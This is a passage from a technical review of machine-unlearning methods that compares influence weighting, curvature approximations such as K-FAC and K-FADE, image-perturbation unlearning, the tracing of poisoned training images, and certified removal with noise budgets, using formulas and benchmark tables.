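$$\frac1N\Big(\|H_{ce}H_{ee}^{-1}H_{ec}\|+\|\nabla_eL_F\|\,\|H_{ee}^{-1}H_{ec}\|+\|H_{ce}H_{ee}^{-1}\|\,\|\nabla_e\ell(z)\|+\|\nabla_eL_F\|\,\|\nabla_e\ell(z)\|\Big).$$

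The blocks $H_{ce}$ and $H_{ec}$ measure how strongly the two parts of the network interact. The bound is small if the two parts interact weakly and the gradients with respect to the feature extractor, $\nabla_eL_F$ and $\nabla_e\ell(z)$, are small. Fan and colleagues assume that both conditions hold.

The assumption about gradients is reasonable for a typical image that the network fits well. It is least reliable for unusual images that the network still fits badly, whose weights matter most, because correcting those errors may require different features.

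If the network has fully memorized an unusual image, the image's gradients are close to zero in every layer, so the two estimates agree, but both may be far too low. The influence function makes the same error for a point with a leverage of 1. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment with frozen features, the understatement was large because retraining only the last layer hid nearly all of the memorization.

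One of the ablations is also hard to reconcile with the theory. With accuracy on the forgotten class at almost 0%, scores from the last layer left test accuracy at 92.31%, while scores from all layers left it at 89.14% and took over eight times as long to compute. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that more accurate influence estimates improve unlearning. But in the guarantee, the whole-network estimate is the target that the classifier-level estimate should approach. If the target gives worse results than its approximation, closeness to the target cannot explain why IMU works. The whole-network estimate may be unreliable because its Hessian is nearly singular.

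IMU also computes its Hessian on the forget set, whereas the Newton step uses the Hessian of the retain set. When Fan and colleagues computed the Hessian on all the training data, test accuracy rose from 92.89% to 93.69%, but running time rose from 56 to 345 seconds. This small gain also required the retain data, which IMU is designed to do without.

### Deleting random images

Random-instance deletion should be a better test of graded effort, because a retrained model fails mainly on the memorized images. An ideal method would change the model's predictions on those images but not on the others.

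Fan and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The last column below shows the accuracy score used in the experiments on memorized forget sets, calculated here from Fan and colleagues' averages. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 94.33 | 99.93 | 94.42 | 1 |
| No unlearning | 99.47 | 100.00 | 94.61 | 0.946 |
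| IMU | 98.64 | 99.06 | 93.62 | 0.941 |
| NPO | 98.74 | 98.83 | 92.98 | 0.932 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.06 | 99.03 | 92.98 | 0.931 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.04 | 98.75 | 92.88 | 0.927 |

IMU was the best of the four methods, but the untouched model was closer to the retrained one by this score. IMU closed only 16% of the gap to the retrained model's forget accuracy. It also lowered accuracy slightly more on the retained images (0.94 points) than on the deleted ones (0.83 points), so the forgetting wasn't specific to the deleted images. A membership inference attack labelled 3% of the deleted images as unseen after IMU, compared with 13% for the retrained model.

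The result was somewhat better on CIFAR-100, where networks memorize more images. IMU lowered forget accuracy from 97.69% to 93.55%, still far above the retrained model's 75.71%. The accuracy score rose from 0.745 without unlearning to 0.766 with IMU.

When Fan and colleagues deleted half of CIFAR-10, IMU came closest to the retrained model used as the reference, but that model looks faulty. It classified 73.00% of the deleted images and 80.56% of the test images correctly. Wu and colleagues proved that these two accuracies should be equal on average for a random forget set, and with 25,000 deleted images, chance cannot explain a gap of over seven points. The retrained model also classified only 82.74% of its training images correctly, which suggests that its training was incomplete.

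IMU's structure helps explain why its success with classes doesn't carry over to individual memorized images. The classifier only has to lower one of its ten outputs to remove a class, but to forget a single memorized truck image, it would have to lower the truck score for that image while keeping it high for images with almost the same features. RUM avoids part of this difficulty by choosing a different unlearning method for memorized images, rather than varying the strength of one method.

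### What stays in the features

Changing only the classifier leaves intact whatever the earlier layers learned from the deleted data. Someone with access to the network's weights could replace the edited classifier with one trained on the unchanged features. A forget accuracy of zero would not rule this out, because it depends on the edited classifier.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen layers may remain partly vulnerable to sophisticated probing. They argue that influence weights work with any update, so an operator who needs deeper forgetting could apply them to more layers or to the whole network. This is right in principle, but changing all the layers badly damaged the model in their own test. They leave better combinations to future work.

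They note two other limits. Computation grows with the size of the forget set because every point needs its own score, and scoring points in batches would save time but add error. Outliers and adversarial examples can also distort the scores. If a method concentrates its effort on extreme points, someone could draw that effort away from the rest of the forget set by inflating a few scores.

### Weights from influence and from confidence

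NPO (negative preference optimization), which researchers developed for language models, also weights gradient ascent, but it uses the model's confidence. If $p_i$ is the current model's probability for the correct label or response and $q_i$ is the original model's, point $i$ has the weight

$$\frac{2p_i^\beta}{p_i^\beta+q_i^\beta}.$$

Every weight is 1 at the start, when $p_i=q_i$, so the first step is plain gradient ascent. A point's weight then falls as the model forgets it. When the point's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, its weight is 0.18 with $\beta=1$ but still 0.89 with $\beta=0.1$, which is why NPO with $\beta=0.1$ behaved much like unweighted GradDiff in Zhao and colleagues' MNIST tests.

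Influence weights set how strongly the ascent pushes on each point at the start, and by default they stay fixed as the model changes. Confidence weights start out equal for all points and slow the ascent later. Multiplying them would combine the two effects. The operator can't tell from either weight when a point has reached the loss it would have under retraining. For a typical image in a random forget set, $p_i$ should hardly change, but NPO's weight begins to fall only after $p_i$ has fallen.

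In one class-forgetting run, NPO quickly reduced forget accuracy to 2.37%, and test accuracy then fell from 92.01% to 85.89%. IMU forgot the class more slowly and kept test accuracy near 92.60%. Influence weights are uneven by design, but Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work that found NPO distributes forgetting unevenly between points because it depends on the original model.

A theorem about logistic regression is meant to show that weighting limits how far the parameters drift. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$ on $n$ points, the squared drift, measured through the model's outputs, is at most

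$$\eta^2\lambda_{\max}^2\,n\,t^2\,w_{\max}^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on the inputs and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. For plain gradient ascent, $w_{\max}=1$. IMU's weights add up to 1, so its largest weight is smaller and the bound is tighter. But a smaller step size would tighten the bound for gradient ascent in the same way. For a fixed total weight, the bound is lowest when all the weights are equal, so it offers no argument for making them follow influence.

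IMU is not clearly better in tests on language models either. On the TOFU benchmark of fictional authors, using a Llama model with three billion parameters, IMU scored 0.33 for general usefulness, NPO 0.28, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference, 0.35. PrivLeak compares a membership inference attack on the unlearned model with the same attack on a retrained one, so the ideal value is zero. SimNPO scored −12, NPO 80 and IMU −83.

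In a smaller test with synthetic sequences, Fan and colleagues measured the divergence between each method's outputs and those of a retrained model. IMU had the lowest divergence on retained sequences (1.83, against 1.95 for NPO) and the highest on forgotten ones (3.96, against 3.46 for NPO). They count the higher divergence on forgotten sequences as better forgetting, but if the retrained model is the standard, IMU was the furthest from the correct result on those sequences.

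IMU's scores also omit each forget point's effect on the retain set. Two points can contribute equally to the forget loss even if ascent on one changes the model's behavior on the retain set much more. *RapidUn* (2025), a method for language models, estimates influence in both directions between forget and retain examples and combines the results into weights before unlearning starts. This requires at least a sample of the retain set.

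### Soft weights for fairness and robustness

Operators can also use influence to weight the whole training set when the goal is to repair a model rather than delete anyone's data. They sometimes use unlearning to make a model fairer or harder to fool by removing the training points that contribute most to the problem. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* that full removal is too blunt for this purpose.

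They trained a linear model on Adult, a dataset of census records, and measured each record's leave-one-out effect on fairness (the difference in average predictions between two groups of people), robustness (the loss on inputs that an attacker has slightly altered), and ordinary test loss. A record's effect on test loss had almost no correlation with its effect on fairness (−0.11) or robustness (−0.16), so removing the records that harm fairness most can reduce accuracy. Removal also treats borderline records the same as the worst ones. About half of all records made the model less fair and three quarters made it less robust, which is far too many to delete.

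Their alternative gives each training point a change in weight, $\epsilon_i$. A value of −1 deletes the point, 0 leaves it alone, −0.3 removes 30% of its weight, and a positive value makes it count for more. Let $m_i$ be the estimated change in unfairness if point $i$ is deleted, and $u_i$ the estimated change in test loss. The weights solve a quadratic program:

$$\min_\epsilon\;-\sum_i\epsilon_im_i+\lambda\sum_i\epsilon_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\epsilon_im_i\le\Delta,\qquad\sum_i\epsilon_iu_i\ge0.$$

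The objective reduces unfairness while keeping the changes small. The first constraint keeps the correction from exceeding the current unfairness $\Delta$, because a larger correction would create a bias in the other direction. The second allows no predicted rise in test loss. For robustness, $m_i$ measures the loss on altered inputs instead.

If neither constraint is active, the solution is $\epsilon_i=m_i/2\lambda$, so each point's change is proportional to its influence. If only the test-loss constraint is active, the solution removes the part of $m$ that lies along $u$:

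$$\epsilon=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big(m-\frac{m^\top u}{u^\top u}\,u\Big).$$

Suppose three points have $m=(-3,-1,2)$ and $u=(1,-1,0)$, and $\lambda=4$. Fairness alone would give changes of −0.375, −0.125 and 0.25, but these would raise the test loss. The constrained solution is −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25. It takes less weight from the first point because that point helps accuracy, and more from the second because that point harms it. The third point, whose deletion would make the model less fair, gains weight.

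The operator then updates the model with the usual influence formula, multiplying each point's contribution by its weight $\epsilon_i$, or uses the same weights in another unlearning method. Gradient ascent is the special case where the weight is −1 for every forget point and 0 for the rest. Because the program has a closed-form solution, computing the weights took 0.03% of the running time of influence-based unlearning.

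*Beyond Binary Erasure*, a later version of the study by Qiao, Ding and colleagues, compared soft weights with full removal on four datasets of census records, bank customers, faces and online comments. With the influence function on a linear model, soft weights improved fairness by 10.6% to 97.2% relative to full removal, robustness by 0.5% to 14.2%, and accuracy by up to 13.3%. The largest fairness gain was on the bank data, but it was small in absolute terms because the original unfairness was only about 0.03 or less. Across all the unlearning methods tested, fairness worsened in only two cases, and only slightly. In 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, model and target, at least one method with soft weights improved both the target and accuracy over the original model.

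The estimates behind these weights are better supported than IMU's scores. On the census data, Qiao and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 or higher between estimated and actual leave-one-out changes in accuracy, fairness and robustness. But they tested only a linear model and the last layer of a small network, where the loss is convex.

They also prove that some set of weights can improve fairness and accuracy together, to first order, if the gradients of the two goals don't lie along the same line and the training points' gradients span all directions in parameter space. The second condition makes the method flexible, because positive and negative weights on the training points can then move the parameters slightly in any direction. The method is then using the training points to steer the model towards a goal.

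Soft weights are unsuitable for meeting a legal duty to delete. Changing a person's weight by −0.25 would leave three quarters of their influence in the model, and a positive change would strengthen the influence of someone who had asked for erasure. The changes to everyone else's weights would move the model further from one retrained without that person. Qiao and colleagues say they don't try to erase any sample completely, so they don't judge the method by forget accuracy or membership inference.

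Repair also tolerates errors in the influence estimates better than deletion does. After changing the weights, an operator can measure fairness and accuracy on held-out data and undo the change if the estimates were wrong. Checking a deletion in the same way requires comparing the model with a retrained one, and the operator was trying to avoid retraining.

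## Do better curvature estimates bring the result closer to retraining?

Weighting the forget points cannot make up for missing curvature information. *Obliviate* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, proves that a plain gradient step cannot in general reach the retrained model unless the loss curves equally in every direction. Influence-based methods therefore need a usable substitute for the inverse Hessian, and every substitute omits some curvature information.

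### What each approximation leaves out

The table compares the main choices for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights.

| Approximation | Numbers stored for the layer | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (plain gradient step) | 0 | All differences in curvature |
| Diagonal | 1 million | All interactions between parameters |
| Gauss–Newton matrix, one block per layer | 1 trillion | Interactions between layers, and the curvature of the outputs as the parameters change |
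| K-FAC | 2 million | Also the link between a layer's inputs and its gradients |
| EK-FAC | 3 million | The same link, except that it corrects the strength of the curvature |

Interactions matter when parameters have overlapping effects. Suppose two parameters each have a curvature of 1 on the retain set and an interaction of 0.9, so their effects nearly cancel when they move in opposite directions. For a forget gradient of (1, −1), the exact step is (10, −10), but a diagonal approximation, which ignores the interaction, gives (1, −1). For a gradient of (1, 1), the diagonal step is almost twice as long as the exact step.

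The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps interactions but drops the part of the Hessian that can be negative. Hong and colleagues explain that in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the dropped part contains only interactions between layers. A method that treats each layer separately therefore loses nothing more by using the Gauss–Newton matrix. Ignoring the interactions between layers is harder to justify. Theory for networks with one hidden layer suggests that they fade as the number of classes grows, but it doesn't cover deeper networks.

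Even one layer's block is too large to store, so K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) splits it into two small matrices. For a single weight, the Gauss–Newton curvature is the average of $a^2g^2$, where $a$ is the weight's input and $g$ is the gradient at its output. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $g^2$ instead. For the whole layer, it uses

$$G\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top],$$

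where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Inverting the large matrix then only requires inverting $A$ and $S$.

K-FAC's shortcut is exact if inputs $a$ and gradients $g$ are independent. Suppose instead that, for a single weight, both equal 1 on the same half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is 0.5, but K-FAC gives 0.25, so the step is twice as long as it should be. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, makes another pass over the data to measure the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions. This corrects the single-weight example, but with many weights the directions can also be wrong. Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's incorrect curvature values along its directions caused most of the error in their tests, except in briefly trained networks.

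Conjugate gradient and LiSSA avoid these structural simplifications, but in large models they usually estimate curvature from small batches. McKinney and colleagues rejected both methods for language models because an update based on a small batch would preserve the model's behaviour on only a small part of the retain set.

Another option is to change fewer parameters. In *Deeper Understanding of Black-box Predictions via Generalized Influence Functions*, Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023) suspect that influence updates accumulate errors in parameters that have little to do with the deleted data. They select the parameters with the largest outputs or gradients on that data and hold the rest fixed, while accounting for how the selected parameters affect the gradients of the fixed ones. In small image models, updating 5% of the parameters removed whole classes with little loss of test accuracy.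 Their version of LiSSA also always converges once the loss is scaled down far enough, because it uses the square of the Hessian, which has no negative curvature. It can still converge to a wrong answer, because when every parameter is selected it gives the ordinary influence function, which points in the wrong direction wherever the curvature is negative.

### K-FADE

McKinney and colleagues built K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure) to make language models less likely to produce the forget set while changing their other outputs as little as possible. Let $\delta$ be a small change in the parameters, $g$ the gradient of the forget loss $L_F$, and $G$ the Gauss–Newton matrix on the retain set. K-FADE treats forgetting as linear:

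$$L_F(\theta+\delta)\approx L_F(\theta)+g^\top\delta.$$

It measures change on the retain set by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the new output probabilities. The divergence is zero at $\delta=0$ and cannot be negative, so it has no linear term there, and to second order it is

$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta.$$

The best step raises the forget loss as much as possible while keeping $\delta^\top G\delta$ at a fixed value $\alpha^2$. Its direction is $G^{-1}g$. Since $G$ is nearly singular, K-FADE adds damping and computes

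$$r=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g,\qquad \delta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{g^\top r}}\,r.$$

The square root sets the length of the step. With any damping, the predicted KL divergence on the retain set is at most $\alpha^2/2$, so $\alpha$ limits the predicted side effects. McKinney and colleagues found that setting the length this way made consecutive steps more stable and let them change the damping without retuning the step size.

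The budget replaces the Newton step's own length, so someone has to choose it. In the five-point regression, with $G$ averaged over the retain set and no damping, reaching the retrained slope takes $\alpha=0.8$ when deleting the far point and about 0.22 for two ordinary points. Using 0.8 for the ordinary points would raise the slope by 0.33 instead of 0.089.

The full algorithm can split the forget set into equal parts and take one step for each, re-estimating $G$ before every step. It changes only weights in the network's feed-forward layers. Including the forget set in $G$ generally made the updates disturb other outputs more, which supports using the retain set's curvature in the Newton step.

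### How close K-FADE comes to a retrained model

On TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, McKinney and colleagues deleted 5% or 10% of the authors from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and compared the result with a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. For every question about a deleted author, they computed how probable several wrong answers were relative to the right one. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how these ratios are distributed in the two models. *Model utility* combines nine measures of performance on retained authors, real authors and world facts.

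The table gives results for deleting 10% of the authors. SOUL is an earlier method that uses a diagonal approximation. The last two columns measure word overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, retained authors | Overlap, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
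| SOUL | $6\times10^{-14}$ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| GradDiff | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | $2\times10^{-16}$ | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

K-FADE needed only one step. For the smaller forget set, its forget quality was 0.87, against 0.63 for SimNPO.

A forget quality of 0.85 means that the test found no clear difference between the models in one kind of ratio, not that the models are 85% alike. Other measures do show differences. On questions about retained authors, the K-FADE model's answers overlapped with the correct ones little more than half as much as the retrained model's did. Its answers about forgotten authors were also less fluent. Asked about one author's genre, the retrained model named a wrong genre in a normal sentence, while the K-FADE model repeated the author's first name.

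The researchers also selected the results favorably. They tried a range of step sizes, and the table reports the runs with the highest product of forget quality and utility. Selecting runs this way requires a retrained model.

A smaller experiment tests the value of better curvature estimates more directly. McKinney and colleagues used the language model Phi-1.5 and the same 10% of authors, and changed only the curvature approximation. K-FAC and EK-FAC reached high forget quality with far less change on the retain set than a diagonal approximation did. These two performed about equally well, so on this task most of the benefit came from including interactions between parameters within each layer, not from EK-FAC's correction of their strengths.

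The better approximation can use up the time unlearning is meant to save. Fitting EK-FAC on the whole retain set took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning. K-FAC, or EK-FAC fitted on fewer examples, was faster and lost little quality. An operator could also store the curvature and reuse it for later requests, but the stored matrix would still reflect the data to be deleted.

K-FADE also suppressed hazardous knowledge well. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks, eight steps lowered the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 64.3% to 30.1% on biology and from 44.7% to 27.7% on cybersecurity. Two other methods, RMU and ELM, suppressed the answers about equally well, but K-FADE changed the model's outputs on ordinary instructions least, with an average KL divergence of 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU and 0.067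 for ELM. After K-FADE, the model still produced gibberish when asked how a virus enters a cell.

For all three methods, 200 steps of fine-tuning on related biology papers restored nearly all of the lost accuracy on biology questions. Adding the stored K-FADE update to the fine-tuned model lowered accuracy again, and this worked better than reapplying the other methods' updates. Reapplying an update only helps a company that has not released its model's weights.

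McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They do not know how much error comes from linearising the network or from assuming that training had converged. They aim to restrict what a model outputs, which they distinguish from honouring the requests of people who withdraw their data, where an operator cannot delete less thoroughly to keep the model useful. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) describes a related method that uses K-FAC to propose an update and then checks it on the actual model. Its local solution also does not solve the full nonlinear problem.

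### Reusing one point's direction

Some methods save computation by avoiding a new inverse-Hessian product for each deletion. Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, compute the influence update for one point $z$ and reuse its direction for similar points. If removing $z$ moved the parameters from $w^*$ to $w_z$, they remove a similar point $x$ by setting

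$$w_x=w_z+\frac{\alpha+1}{1-s_z}\,(w_z-w^*).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the correlation between the features of $x$ and $z$, and $s_z$ is the self-influence of $z$. On a linear model of house prices, this was 82 times faster, taking 2.07 milliseconds per point instead of 169.54.

The rule is flawed because even when the two points are uncorrelated and $\alpha$ is zero, it moves the model at least as far as it did for $z$, in the same direction. The extra 1 enters the derivation when Thakur and colleagues use the Hessian of the whole training loss to estimate how the gradient at $x$ changes after $z$ is removed. They should use only the Hessian at $x$. The rule also ignores labels. Two points with identical features and errors of opposite sign need opposite updates, but the rule moves the model the same way for both.

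In the paper's experiments, the shortcut's results moved further from those of ordinary influence updates as the number of deletions grew. For logistic regression on MNIST, the distance between the two sets of parameters rose from 0.51 after five deletions to 23.9 after 50. On CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy score relative to a retrained model was 0.950, compared with 0.920 for the better of two versions of RUM. This is weak evidence, because the original model can score almost as high after a random deletion without any unlearning. The privacy result is even harder to interpret, because the paper defines a lower success rate for membership inference attacks as better but presents the highest rate in its comparison, 0.660, as a strength of the method.

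### Influence through altered images

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues published a controlled test of a more indirect use of influence. Deep Perturbation Learning (DPL), originally a way to improve ordinary training, alters training images instead of editing the parameters directly. To adapt it to deletion, they computed $v=H^{-1}g$ for the forget set and changed each image $x$ in the direction

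$$\nabla_x\big\langle\nabla_\theta\ell(x,y),\,-v\big\rangle.$$

Training on the altered images should then move the parameters along $v$, towards the retrained model. Changing the images can only approximate this movement, because there may be no combination of pixels that produces a gradient in exactly the right direction.

The researchers deleted 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They repeated the test with three seeds, each with its own retrained model, and fixed the conditions for success in advance. Their audit of the public code found two errors:

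- The code computed the image changes on randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled copies, but added them to the original images. A change meant for a mirrored photograph could therefore land on the wrong side.
- The changes to the labels were too small for the computer's number format, so the labels stayed the same.

They corrected the first error and tested only the image changes. The table compares two existing methods with the best DPL model for the first seed, a choice that favours DPL. The last column averages the differences from the retrained model over the three accuracies and the attack score.

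| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack score | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 94.58 | 100.00 | 94.39 | 12.38 | 0 |
| SalUn | 99.04 | 99.94 | 94.27 | 10.04 | 1.75 |
| AMUN | 99.72 | 99.78 | 93.47 | 2.92 | 3.94 |
| DPL | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.53 | 0.48 | 4.37 |

DPL preserved accuracy but removed essentially nothing. Compared with the same update on unaltered images, it moved the model slightly further from retraining in two seeds (by 0.063 and 0.033 points) and slightly closer in the third (by 0.011). But test accuracy fell by 0.33 points in the third seed, so DPL failed the test in all three seeds.

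DPL did little better when used to support another unlearning method. When added to one to preserve accuracy, it met the conditions in one of three seeds. As a starting point for AMUN's altered images, it met them in none and added 47 to 63 seconds of computation in the three-seed test. A check on a larger image dataset was inconclusive about whether DPL can delete data, because the evaluation code prepared the images differently from the training code.

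Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion to random-instance deletion and to the direction their solver could compute. That direction was probably a poor estimate. After 20 iterations of conjugate gradient, the remaining error was 98.5% of the error for a zero step, and 80 iterations reduced it only to 98.0%. The image directions after 20 and 80 iterations had a cosine similarity of 0.219, where 1 would mean the same direction. The study is good evidence against this procedure, but it did not test an accurate inverse Hessian.

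### Tracing a poisoned prediction

Influence estimates can also help find the data that needs removing. In a poisoning attack, someone alters a few training images so that the model makes a chosen mistake. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) started with one misclassified test image and tried to identify the poisoned training images that caused the error. They then retrained the model without any of the images they had flagged, and counted the attack as removed if it succeeded on fewer than 5% of poisoned test images.

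Thresholding EK-FAC's influence scores removed the attack in only three of six combinations of attack and dataset. Δ-Influence, proposed as a remedy, looks at how the scores change. It gives the test image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it, then recomputes every training image's influence. A poisoned image helps produce one particular mistake, so its score should fall sharply when the test image and label no longer match that mistake. Clean images' scores show no consistent pattern. The method flags a training image if its score falls far enough under nearly all the transformations.

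Δ-Influence removed the attack in all six cases. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each method found and, in brackets, the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern over the image | 100% (2.9%) | 100% (13.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, hidden changes with correct labels | 17.4% (0.8%) | 19.4% (3.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 67.1% (2.8%) | 99.1% (17.6%) |
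| CIFAR-100, faint pattern over the image | 96.8% (0.9%) | 100% (2.9%) |
| CIFAR-100, hidden changes with correct labels | 47.2% (0.4%) | 62.4% (2.1%) |
| CIFAR-100, small patch | 70.0% (3.2%) | 96.9% (37.3%) |

Most flagged images were still clean. In the fourth row, Δ-Influence caught all 125 poisoned images but also flagged roughly 4,200 clean ones, while EK-FAC flagged about 13,000. These mistakes did little harm to retraining and continued training, but SCRUB lost accuracy because it applied gradient ascent to the clean images too.

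The second row shows how uneven influence can be. Removing the images that Δ-Influence flagged, which included about a fifth of the poisoned ones, reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, while removing the other four fifths of the poisoned images left it at 100%. The first set also contained clean images, so the comparison is not quite even, but a small minority of the poisoned images seems to have caused nearly all of the attack's success.

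Δ-Influence also uses EK-FAC, so the improvement did not come from better curvature estimates. A raw score also reflects whatever else a training image shares with the test image, and comparing scores before and after the transformation filters some of that out. EK-FAC alone did better on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it removed all three attacks. But its false alarms lowered test accuracy after retraining, which for the patch attack was 68.7%, compared with 79.7% for Δ-Influence.

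### Why these results can all be right

K-FADE, DPL and Δ-Influence use the inverse Hessian differently. K-FADE applies the estimated direction directly to the parameters. DPL has to pass it through pixel changes and a round of training, and either step could lose the signal even if the direction were exact. In the poisoning experiments, EK-FAC only ranks the training images, and retraining removes the influence of the poisoned ones. The ranking can fail because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by a hundred to one. K-FADE doesn't have this problem because the operator already knows what to delete.

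The TOFU and CIFAR-10 experiments also deleted different kinds of data. TOFU removes every question about an author, which leaves little in the retain set that would help a model give the forgotten answers, so the retrained model behaves very differently from the original on those questions. After a random deletion from CIFAR-10, the retrained model's predictions change mainly on the few memorized images. TOFU may also suit local approximations better, because the original and retrained models start from the same pretrained parameters and are fine-tuned only briefly, while the CIFAR-10 models train from scratch and can end up much further apart.

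Finally, K-FADE could score well without accurately estimating the result of retraining, because on TOFU suppressing the forgotten answers partly coincides with imitating the retrained model. The two goals differ when records are deleted at random. The Phi-1.5 experiment therefore supports K-FAC over a diagonal approximation for removing groups of related facts from a fine-tuned model. An equivalent test for scattered individual records would apply both approximations to the same random deletion and compare the predictions on each deleted record with those of several retrained models.

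## Can each point's influence be bounded in advance?

K-FADE came close to a retrained model on TOFU, but nothing limits how far off it could be for another request. *Certified removal*, the guarantee behind the method of Guo and colleagues, sets such a limit. Let $M$ be the model after a deletion and $M'$ a model retrained without the deleted data. For every set $T$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[M\in T]}{\Pr[M'\in T]}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

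With $\varepsilon=0.1$, no outcome is more than about 11% more likely for one model than for the other, so someone who inspects the parameters learns almost nothing about whether the data was ever in the training set. With $\varepsilon=1$, the ratio of the two probabilities can reach about 2.7. A weaker version adds a small allowance $\delta$ for cases where the ratio exceeds these limits.

The guarantee needs random noise to hide any remaining difference between the updated parameters and the retrained ones, because even a small difference can reveal that a deleted point was in the data. In the two-group model, retraining from zero without the second group's point leaves $b$ at exactly 0, so an update that leaves $b$ at 0.001 reveals that the point was there.

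### The removal budget

Guo and colleagues add the noise during training, before any request arrives. They minimise the usual loss plus a random linear term $\xi^\top\theta$, where each entry of $\xi$ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. At the minimum, the gradient of the usual loss is therefore $-\xi$ instead of zero. After a deletion, the Newton step moves the model close to the new minimum but leaves a small gradient. If this gradient is much smaller than $\sigma$, an observer can't distinguish its effect from that of a slightly different draw of $\xi$.

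The guarantee holds as long as the lengths of all the leftover gradients add up to no more than a budget set by the noise. This budget is $\sigma\varepsilon/\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, or about $0.23\sigma$ for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$. When deletions have used it up, the operator has to retrain.

For least squares, the Newton step is exact and uses none of the budget, even for the far point in the five-point regression. For logistic regression, the leftover gradient has a length of at most

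$$\gamma\,\|X\|\,\|d\|\,\|Xd\|,$$

where $d$ is the Newton step, $X$ holds the retained inputs, and $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature of the loss changes. Because $d$ appears twice, a step that is ten times as long in the same direction uses a hundred times as much of the budget. A single outlier whose step is a hundred times as long as an ordinary point's would use up a budget that could cover 10,000 ordinary deletions. When Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the digits with the longest steps were oddly shaped and those with the shortest were typical.

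An operator could instead assume that every deletion leaves the largest gradient that deleting any point could leave. This worst-case bound needs no calculation for individual points, but on the digits it was several orders of magnitude higher than the bound above, so the same noise would cover far fewer deletions. Even the tighter bound was well above the true leftover gradient.

In a test on a million photographs of scenes, adding noise and a stronger penalty on large parameters let the model support over 10,000 deletions with $\varepsilon=1$, but lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The guarantee covered only a linear classifier on top of a network that other researchers had trained on public images. The method does not support non-convex losses, so it can't certify a deletion from the network itself.

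### Fitting the noise to the request

The operator can also wait and add noise only when a request arrives, when the point to be deleted is known. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, delete a point $z$ by running $K$ noisy gradient steps on the retain set after $T$ ordinary training steps. At training step $k$, the point shifts the parameters by its gradient times the step size $\eta$. If each later step shrinks differences between two training runs by at least a factor $c\le1$, the total shift is at most

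$$N_z=\sum_{k<T}c^{\,T+K-1-k}\,\eta\,\|\nabla\ell(z,\theta_k)\|,$$

and the noise needed is proportional to $N_z$. In the five-point regression, if training starts from a slope of zero, the far point's first gradient is 32 times an ordinary point's. By the end of training, it is four times as large.

They tested a version of this method, which also adds some noise during training, on a linear model that predicts how far away each part of a room is in a photograph. The training set had 38,400 image patches. The median patch needed 11 times less noise for certification than the worst one, and 98.9% of patches needed at most half as much as the worst. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the test error after deletion was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the five patches they examined closely, though 3 metres is still a large error for a room. Uniform noise gave an error of 4.5 metres with the same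 method of calculation and 5.4 metres with an earlier one.

The experiment also shows that a Newton certificate is weaker when training is unfinished. After 1,000 training steps, the method of Guo and colleagues could guarantee only $\varepsilon\approx4{,}000$, which is too large to be meaningful. It became competitive with the per-point method after about 5,000 steps, when training had nearly converged. The per-point method gave $\varepsilon$ values between roughly 1 and 10 throughout.

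Noise that depends on the deleted point can reveal something about that point. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) avoids this by making the noise depend only on the retain set, which is the same whether the model was unlearned or retrained. Suppose an operator publishes the median of values between 0 and 100, and the retained values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The deleted value could have shifted the median of 3 by at most 0.5, so the noise has to hide a shift of that size. A guarantee for every possible dataset would also have to cover one with three 0s and two 100s, where adding another 100 moves the median from 0 to 50. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the required noise efficiently.

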